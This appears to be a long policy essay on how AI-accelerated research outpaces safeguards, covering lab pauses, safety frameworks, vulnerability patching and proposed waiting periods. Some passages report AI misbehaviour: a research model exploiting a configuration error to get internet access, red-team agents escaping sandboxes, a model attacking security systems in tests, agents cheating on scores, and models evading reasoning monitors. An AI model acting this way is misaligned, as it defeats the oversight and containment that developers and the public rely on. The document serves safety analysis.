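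OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to deploy.

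The second reason to slow down was Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical for cyber and paused all internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These covered isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

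Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI was the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI had also never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

On August 18, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for environments that met the new requirements, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work there first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed Astra's Critical rating four days later, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

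OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release slipped by some weeks and that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would initially get its full cyber abilities.

OpenAI also had better evidence about Astra's behaviour by then. It had built tests around the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, adding tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

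The new defences still had gaps. In September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models again. This time it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

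OpenAI reported on October 23 that it had fixed the flaws, barred its training environments from the internet, and ended the pause on October 1, resuming training and internal use of its leading models.

The two pauses show that stopping can give a company time to prepare missing safeguards, at least when those safeguards are mostly software. OpenAI needed only weeks because it was extending monitoring and isolation it already had. It could not have moved from SL3 to SL5 in 11 days, and if that move takes three years, few companies would pause for long enough.

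The August pause also came after Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The model probably had its Critical abilities by the time OpenAI tested it, so for some time the company had a Critical model without all the protections it considered necessary. The pause limited what people and the model could do, but the weights already existed and someone could have stolen them.

A company can also pause only part of its work, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, but that buys less time. Suppose that a company slows its progress from *m* to *q* times the baseline rate until its safeguards are ready. To keep its models from crossing the threshold before then, it has to hold the slower pace for

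(*mS* − *G*)/(*m* − *q*) months.

In the example with 18-month safeguards and thresholds 24 months apart, a multiplier of 2 means the company has to stop completely for six months. If it only slows to the baseline rate, it has to do so for a year. If it slows to 1.5 times the baseline rate, the formula gives 24 months, which is longer than the safeguards take to build, so this slowdown would not be enough even if it began on the first day of that work.

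A company that pauses alone gains time to prepare safeguards only for its own models. Its rivals' models keep approaching the same thresholds, and the company falls behind. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for abandoning its implied promise to pause.

### From safety levels to roadmaps

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, several months before OpenAI's first pause. Under its earlier if-then policies, if a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would apply a matching set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI, the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current models and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place in time.

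Version 3.0 dropped the implied pause and specifies safeguards only for the next level. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. The old policy required SL4 security at a later level, but Anthropic now treats it as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also used to promise that when a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. At its present AI research threshold, it commits to pursue the relevant goals in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

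The roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. They include starting ambitious research projects on information security and developing automated attacks on Anthropic's systems that find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

One of several reasons it gave for the change was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Faster AI progress would make this problem worse.

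Another reason was that Anthropic doubted it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic could have written easier standards for ASL-4 and ASL-5 that it was sure to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. GovAI adds that burdensome requirements gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

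The obvious criticism is that Anthropic has given up preparing ahead just when faster AI progress makes it more necessary. With a multiplier of 2, the company in the example has to start on the higher level's safeguards before its models reach the lower level. Anthropic's policy no longer specifies what safeguards a level that distant would need, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait if they are late. GovAI makes the related point that without this promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

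Anthropic may have given up less than this suggests. Its old policy left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, so it did not specify what engineers should build for them. The promise to pause also had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and on balance it prefers an honest policy to promises that Anthropic would not keep.

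The old policy did set a deadline that moved with the technology, because Anthropic needed its safeguards sooner if models improved faster. The date of a roadmap goal doesn't adjust in this way. If Anthropic plans to meet a goal in 18 months and the multiplier is 2, models will have made 36 months' worth of baseline progress by then, even if the work goes to plan. Anthropic could fix much of this by stating which level of ability each goal is meant to precede, and by bringing dates forward when its estimate of the pace of progress rises. GovAI suggests that Anthropic also commit to minimum staffing or spending on its roadmap, which would help long projects start early even while the thresholds remain vague.

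A company can also prepare without knowing which model will need the protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. The government would start with small, very secure data centres that could run models but not do their main training. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out after training to need SL5. Full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

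Having the option would not slow AI development until someone used it, and most of the work would be finished before anyone raised the alarm. If only six months of installation remained in a five-year project, a company with a multiplier of 2 would need to raise the alarm one year of baseline progress before the threshold, instead of ten.

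## Can AI research speed up defences as much as dangers?

The lead times above assume that improvements in AI don't change how fast people build safeguards. But if AI speeds up research in general, it should speed up research on safeguards too, and danger thresholds could then arrive sooner without leaving anyone less protected. This is the strongest reply to the argument that faster AI research brings other dangers closer. Evidence from 2026 supports it for some kinds of safety research and for finding software flaws, but much less strongly for the work that comes afterwards, such as installing fixes, testing vaccines and passing laws.

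### How much faster defences must become

In the earlier example, a multiplier of 2 brings the higher threshold from 24 months away to 12, while the safeguards take 18 months. If AI also halves the time needed for the safeguards, to nine months, the company finishes them three months before the threshold. A general speed-up can also shorten the delay for a company that is running late. If the safeguards take 30 months at the baseline rate, the company is six months late, but only three months late when everything happens twice as fast.

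The balance stays the same only if the whole lead time, from the first research to a working protection, shrinks by at least the factor by which AI progress speeds up. Let *S* be the lead time without AI's help, *f* the share of it that AI cannot shorten, and *k* the speed-up on the rest. The new lead time is *S* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*), and it must be no longer than *S*/*m*. This requires

*k* ≥ (1 − *f*)/(1/*m* − *f*).

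The table gives the speed-up needed on the work that AI can shorten. The 1.7 is the multiplier derived above for Anthropic.

| Share of the lead time that AI cannot shorten | Multiplier of 1.7 | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| A quarter | 2.2 | 3 | 9 |
| Half | 5.7 | Would have to be instant | Impossible |
| Three quarters | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

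A modest amount of work that AI research cannot speed up therefore makes a large difference. Whether defences can keep up depends on how much AI helps with the research and how much of the job is research.

### Automated safety research

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that help to build their successors can give as much help to alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as people intend. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that needed little human help to reduce several kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

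The most detailed test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result and build on it.

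A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

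The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary.

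The comparison gives the agents several advantages. The human researchers submitted ideas without seeing how they performed, so they could not improve them, while the agents revised theirs for hours. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so almost any working method would have won. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Noise of that size could not explain the gap on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to the researchers.

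In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65% on an automated audit of those failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging because safety researchers will often have to rely on an existing model to help align a stronger one. But the audit covered only those ten failures, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

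None of this measures how much faster safety research as a whole has become. People still chose the failures and benchmarks, and benchmarks need redesigning as models improve. If that work takes half of a project and AI does not speed it up, the table shows that safety research would only just keep pace with a multiplier of 2, even if experiments were instant.

Feedback is also likely to get slower. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. A 48-hour period is long enough for 96 half-hour training runs but only one two-day test. They conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures also have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet.

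Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Cheating matters more in research that only human judgement can assess, because an agent's mistakes or deceptions could pass as progress.

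### Finding flaws and fixing them

Cybersecurity provides a much larger test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before other companies built similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. If defence only required finding flaws, it would easily have kept up with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

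Organisations that control their own code can also fix it quickly. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. An unreleased Claude model later found flaws in Chrome that Google catalogued as 62 vulnerabilities and patched (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*).

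Open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their products, has been much slower to benefit. Volunteers maintain much of it. By late May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records by November, with 217 marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes dated from after September.

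These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. VulnCheck sells security information, some of the findings are duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Figures from 33 organisations and Anthropic's own scans look better, with over 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, but that is still only about 7%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that Anthropic withheld details outsiders would need to interpret its data. Anthropic says publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

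Much of the delay comes from expert review. OpenSSL, which provides encryption for a large part of the internet, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives as many as 70. In the past year, about one report in ten led to a published vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Engineers still had to investigate the rest, and proving a flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming it is dangerous.

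A patch protects nobody until people install it. The security company Tuskira estimates that large companies take three to five months to go from a private report of a flaw to a running fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Testing an ordinary software package commonly takes two to six weeks of that time. Suppose the whole process takes four months, including one month of testing that can't be shortened. To keep pace with a multiplier of 2, the process would have to finish in two months, so the other three months of work would have to fit into one.

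Skipping tests on patches is risky too. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others within about a week. Hendrix and Faler note a suggestion in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the rush to install patches was breaking systems.

Attackers have fewer steps to complete. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can accept a failed attempt, while a bank has to keep its systems running as it repairs them. An IBM executive quoted in TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* said the time needed to exploit a flaw had fallen from days to as little as 29 minutes. So far, though, the damage from Anthropic's published findings seems limited. VulnCheck attributed 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to the company and found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of them.

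Organisations have begun to adapt. The US government launched a programme called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate repairs, and at least five industry coalitions formed within about two months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, will move to 30 days a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. These deadlines push developers to write patches faster, but they don't make customers install them sooner.

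Defenders could have the advantage in the long run. A company can scan its code before release, so attackers cannot use the flaws it removes. Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs in November that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. If that is right, much of the present backlog comes from applying a new tool to decades of old code, and the period of greatest exposure may be temporary. Stronger models could still find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

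### Vaccines, sensors and laws

Google expects defences to adapt better in cyber than in biology. Its framework says that well-resourced states might be interested in a stolen model with strong cyber skills, but that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" make security above level 2+ probably not worth the innovation it would hold back. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google warns that a leak could be highly damaging because some defences are hard to build. It also recommends level 2+ for these weapons, because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

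The events of 2026 only partly support Google's view of cyber. Automated tools for finding flaws arrived quickly, but social adaptation has been slow wherever a volunteer has to attend to a repair or a customer has to test it. Software still has a great advantage over biology because a developer can copy a finished patch to millions of computers at almost no cost.

Biological defences involve much more work that AI cannot easily shorten. Moderna and US government scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. An AI that produced the design instantly would have saved a few days out of 11 months. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. Participants needed time to develop immunity, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease before they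 could compare the vaccine with a placebo.

AI might shorten some of this by predicting which candidates will fail or by improving production. Detection systems could gain less. AI may help recognise an unfamiliar pathogen in wastewater, but somebody still has to install the equipment, collect samples and learn how often the system gives false alarms.

Biological attackers and defenders both face slow laboratory work, but an attacker can finish it before anyone knows about it, whereas defenders can't start on a vaccine for a new pathogen until they have identified it. Defenders can avoid much of this disadvantage by preparing measures in advance that work against many pathogens, such as masks, air filtration and spare vaccine factories. These require money and construction more than research, so faster research alone will not provide them.

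Laws are also slow, partly by design. Legislators consult the people affected, negotiate and vote, and companies then get time to comply. The EU has given developers two years to bring older models into compliance. At twice the baseline pace, AI would make four years' worth of progress in that time. AI can help officials draft a bill, but they still have to win a majority for it, and the public may not accept a law it had no time to object to.

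Slow adoption could also protect society if it delays harmful uses of AI as much as helpful ones. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote talk, defends the view that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier technologies. Its author studies what, besides capability, determines how people can use AI in practice. But he makes an exception to this view for a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement, which is the concern here. Attackers also do not wait for approval or lengthy tests, so they would avoid many of the delays that slow hospitals and banks.

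### Putting defence first

People who accept these limits sometimes propose speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technology development. In AI, this could mean giving defenders first access to the strongest models, or reserving part of a company's researchers, agents and chips for safety.

Anthropic does the first of these. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that in October the company expanded its restricted-access programme for vetted security teams, with three tiers that allow progressively riskier work. The strictest checks apply to organisations that test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. The head start is useful only if defenders install their fixes before attackers get a similar model, and faster AI progress gives defenders less time to do this.

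Reserving more research effort for safety could take fairly little from other work at first. Suppose that safety gets 10% of a company's research effort. Doubling that share to 20% would cut the effort left for everything else from 90% to 80%, a drop of about 11%. But promises to reserve effort for safety may not last. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superhuman AI, and it dissolved the responsible team less than a year later.

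OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other people's AI. He says defence will be a main focus of how OpenAI deploys its models, and he wants to direct increasingly automated research towards alignment and monitoring. He also warns against using the need for defence to excuse recklessness.

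Competition makes companies unlikely to put defence first when doing so would put them at a serious disadvantage. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. Rival companies have the same reason to continue. They also have a reason to build defences that customers will pay for, such as tools that find flaws in a customer's own code. They earn much less from fixing volunteer-run software, preparing for a pandemic or improving how they monitor their internal models.

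It may also be hard to advance safety without advancing capabilities. Pachocki notes that much of the progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, OpenAI relies heavily on checking a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. This became possible only when developers built models that reason this way.

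This defence is getting weaker as models improve. Models have become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and better pretraining (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) lets them do more without writing any reasoning. Researchers working on monitoring therefore have to make progress just to maintain the same protection. Pachocki does, however, consider GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

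His November essay on perplexity for OpenAI is more specific about the danger. He expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make the full potential acceleration in pretraining safe. He thinks pretraining research could leap forward as suddenly as mathematics, even though it relies more on experiments, because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

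His worry is plausible. An agent with an idea for better pretraining can train a small model and check whether its perplexity falls, but no single number measures whether a monitor would catch a capable model that was trying to hide something.

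## What should crossing an AI research threshold set off in other domains?

If defences can't speed up as much as AI does, a company that crosses an AI research threshold has to revise its plans for biology, cyber and autonomy too. So far, companies have mostly promised to guard the model better and monitor activity inside the company more closely. None of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic requires itself to bring forward biological or cyber evaluations.

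### What the companies have promised

Google relies mainly on security. It recommends level 3 protection for models that reach its acceleration threshold, which may include controls that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. For full automation it recommends level 4, which may also include isolating the weights and strengthening the data centres. This is partly to keep thieves from using such a model to develop other dangerous abilities, which at the automation level could soon go well beyond all Google's other thresholds. Google can still choose weaker security, for example if it matches what other companies give similar models.

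Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at either level or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It doesn't require one for further development.

When Google declares that its acceleration level has been reached, it means AI progress has become substantially faster. Google's framework allows extra tests when progress outgrows the safety buffers, but these tests are currently optional. Google could easily require them whenever it declares the level reached.

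At High for AI research, OpenAI requires only security controls, the same ones it requires at High in biology or cyber. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI research, High in biology and Critical in cyber. The biology and cyber ratings require at least those controls, so the AI research rating apparently added no new requirement. OpenAI does say that by the High threshold for AI research, it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research and security required at Critical.

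At the Critical threshold for AI research, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. As written, this is the strongest response in any of the three frameworks, because a halt stops progress towards every danger threshold. But the same rule applies in cyber, where GPT-6 Astra received a Critical rating in September, and OpenAI still released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A Critical rating for AI research might therefore delay progress much less than the word "halt" suggests, although OpenAI separately requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development.

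For its AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, get better at finding jailbreaks, and reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, it would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude. Once a model crosses the threshold, at least one outside reviewer without a financial interest in the company must examine any Risk Report whose public version leaves out important information.

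Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, unlike those described above, are specific to biology and cyber. It thinks a developer whose model reaches the AI research threshold should make a strong argument that no users, even those backed by the most capable states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard is stricter than the one it recommends for novel biological weapons. Under these recommendations, a model that crossed the AI research threshold would need stronger protection against biological misuse even if its knowledge of biology had not increased.

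Anthropic promises to act on its recommendations in one situation. If it has, or will imminently have, a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger this promise.

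Anthropic's policy used to link domains more directly. Under the October 2024 version, if a model reached the checkpoint for autonomous abilities, Anthropic would do more evaluation and prepare stronger safeguards faster. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it moved to a new set of safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't appear to include either commitment.

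### Six possible responses

| Response | Main cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate again in every domain | Evaluators' time | Current knowledge of the danger |
| Widen safety buffers | Alarms about models still far from danger | Earlier alarms |
| Treat the next danger threshold as reached | Restrictions on legitimate users, or a halt | Protection even if the tests are late or wrong |
| Start building safeguards early | Money and staff, some of it wasted | Less delay later |
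| Tell governments | Possible leaks of commercial secrets | Time for people outside the company to prepare |
| Slow development | Revenue and any lead over rivals | More time in every domain |

The right response depends partly on how the company crossed the threshold. If AI progress has doubled in speed, the company's expected dates for the other thresholds are too late and its buffers are too short. If a model can replace researchers but chips still limit the pace, those dates may hardly have changed, and the company should worry more about theft and about sabotage by the model. Anthropic has a single threshold that covers both cases. Google has separate levels, which make it easier to respond to each case differently, though currently only the recommended security varies between them.

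The company should also retest if more money or chips caused the speed-up. If software progress doubles, Davidson would have the company pause until it knows the cause.

### Testing again and widening buffers

Retesting is most useful when the last tests are old. Suppose a company tested its models four months ago and then learns that progress since then has been twice as fast as it assumed. The models have improved as much as the company expected them to in eight months, so they may already have crossed a threshold that seemed six months away at the time of the tests.

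Companies that release models often would gain less from an extra round of tests. OpenAI, for example, already tests for biology, cyber and AI research capabilities before every major release. The main benefit would come from testing unreleased models that staff already use. One extra round isn't enough if the pace stays high, because the new results will go out of date just as fast, so the company has to shorten its regular testing schedule too.

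If AI progress speeds up, a wider buffer between the alert threshold and the danger threshold can preserve the same warning time. In Google's framework, reaching an alert threshold triggers an assessment and a response plan, but the model doesn't automatically lose features or customers. An early alert therefore causes fairly little disruption, though evaluators can't reliably measure the very wide buffers that a large speed-up would require.

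### Treating the next threshold as reached

A company can avoid the measurement problem by applying the next level's safeguards without waiting for proof that a model needs them, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. A speed-up in AI research is another reason to do this for some thresholds, but not all.

Suppose a company reviews its safeguards every six months. It believes one danger threshold is 6 to 18 months away at the baseline rate and another is 18 to 42 months away, with every date in each range equally likely. The table gives the chance that its models cross each threshold before the next review.

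| Pace of progress in that domain | Chance of crossing the nearer threshold | Chance of crossing the more distant one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% |

At twice the baseline pace, the company has good reason to act on the nearer threshold but little reason to restrict anyone because of the other. The company also has to use the pace for the domain in question. If only half of the extra progress reaches biology, a general doubling raises the pace there to only 1.5 times the baseline, and the chance is 25% instead of 50%.

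A false alarm would impose safeguards for nothing, and how much that matters depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Suppose crossing the nearer threshold without safeguards would do ten times as much harm as applying them six months early. The company should then act whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 10%, which happens at a pace of just 1.2, where 1 means no speedup. Even if four out of five reports that progress had doubled were wrong, and there was no speedup in those cases, the chance of crossing would still be 10%. If acting early means a halt, and the halt does as much harm as it prevents, no alarm could justify it in this calculation.

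How disruptive early precautions would be depends heavily on what a company has said it will do at its next threshold. At the threshold for novel biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It could do most of that before reaching the threshold. OpenAI's next biological level is Critical, which calls for a halt until the company specifies safeguards, so OpenAI would be far more reluctant to treat that level as reached on the basis of a faster trend. It could reduce the disruption by specifying the safeguards in advance, and has apparently begun some of this work.

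### Early safeguards and early notice

A company can start building safeguards long before it applies them. Designing a secure data centre or collecting data for a new filter doesn't affect customers, so the main risk is spending money on the wrong thing. If the company hasn't already started the slowest projects, a good time to start is when a model crosses an AI research threshold.

OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal decision. It could make this commitment more specific by counting a measured speed-up in AI research as evidence that a crossing is likely.

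Clymer and colleagues propose measures suited to a company whose AI agents do much of the research. They want developers to keep understanding the safety-critical parts of training and testing as these become automated, and to detect agents that misuse the company's chips, such as for unauthorised training or weapons research. They also call for security that can stop the theft of AI software that would quickly lead to catastrophic abilities. These measures would reduce the danger inside the company but would not help a hospital or a bank prepare for a biological or cyber danger.

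Clymer and colleagues recommend quickly telling the developer's home government about emerging catastrophic risks. Giving notice takes little effort compared with most other responses, and it reaches the people who run the slowest defences. A health ministry could order protective equipment, and a cyber agency could ask power companies to speed up their repairs. To be useful, the notice has to include revised dates for the other danger thresholds, because a health ministry would learn very little from hearing only that AI now does more of a company's research.

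Current promises fall short of this. Google aims to inform authorities when a model reaches one of the company's main thresholds and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A model could double the pace of AI research without posing such a risk by itself. Anthropic's 30-day period for publishing an analysis of an internal model begins only once Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier.

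Companies may hesitate to disclose a speed-up because the details could help competitors copy it. A confidential notice to a government would reduce that risk, but a government that learns its companies are pulling ahead might press them to go faster.

### Waiting periods

None of the responses so far slows AI progress. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, backed by an international organisation able to inspect and audit them. If the limit were set at the baseline rate, a threshold 12 baseline months away would again be 12 calendar months away, however much AI could speed up research. OpenAI didn't say how to measure the growth.

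On November 30, 2026, Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing AI, a more detailed plan with five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the main measures. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before developing their models further.

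Amodei also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help develop a more advanced one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. It has separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment.

A waiting period puts a ceiling on how many times a year one model can help build the next. It also holds back whatever extra progress the new model would have made during the wait. If the old model gives a multiplier of *m*₁ and the new one would give *m*₂, a wait of *w* days holds back

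(*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *w*

days of baseline progress. The table assumes that the multiplier would rise from 2 to 4 as soon as staff could use the new model, and that work with the old one continues during the wait.

| Wait | Most generations per year in which each model helps build the next | Baseline progress held back | Days until a threshold 180 baseline days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No ceiling | None | 45 |
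| 14 days | 26 | 28 days | 52 |
| 60 days | 6 | 120 days | 75 |
| 90 days | 4 | 180 days | 90 |

In this example, the 90-day wait doubles the time until the threshold. If the new model raised the multiplier only from 1.7 to 2, the same wait would hold back 27 days of baseline progress and delay the threshold by about two weeks. A waiting period therefore slows a company only a little when AI's contribution grows slowly and much more when it jumps, which is when other people most need the time. I think this is an advantage over a fixed pause.

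Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow quick automated tests of the new model, but not a month of careful evaluation. Sixty days would cover an eight-week laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' but leave only four days to analyse the results, while 90 days would leave about a month. The wait would be more useful for other domains if it ended only after evaluators had finished the biological, cyber and autonomy tests, because a company could let a fixed number of days pass without learning anything.

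Someone also has to decide what counts as a new model and as helping to build one. A company could improve an existing model in many small steps, or let the new model write ordinary software that researchers use. Embedded evaluators might notice either, but they would be much less able to estimate how much research progress it had caused.

The six-week delay at Anthropic is harder to assess because only pretraining stopped, while work on existing models and algorithms could continue. Stopping all work for six weeks at twice the baseline pace would have held back 12 weeks of baseline progress, so the true figure is probably smaller. Anthropic said the delay was for security and alignment, so it may not have produced any new protection against biological or cyber misuse.

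### Common limits

Pachocki's proposal of November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would limit how capable models become rather than how fast they improve. Developers would agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he hopes the industry will start with one limit and eventually agree on a series. He also wants shared standards for testing such models and looking for flaws in their safety cases before anyone uses them.

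Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI proposes two principles: AI should be limited in how smart it becomes relative to people, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly, and companies should show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold. In an accompanying post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable. He called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

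A limit on capability leaves companies free to race until they reach it. They might do so in half the expected time, before their safeguards are finished. The limit would then stop them until the safeguards were ready, whereas a waiting period ends on schedule even if they aren't. A waiting period could be used to slow companies' approach to a common limit, which would stop any that reached it too early.

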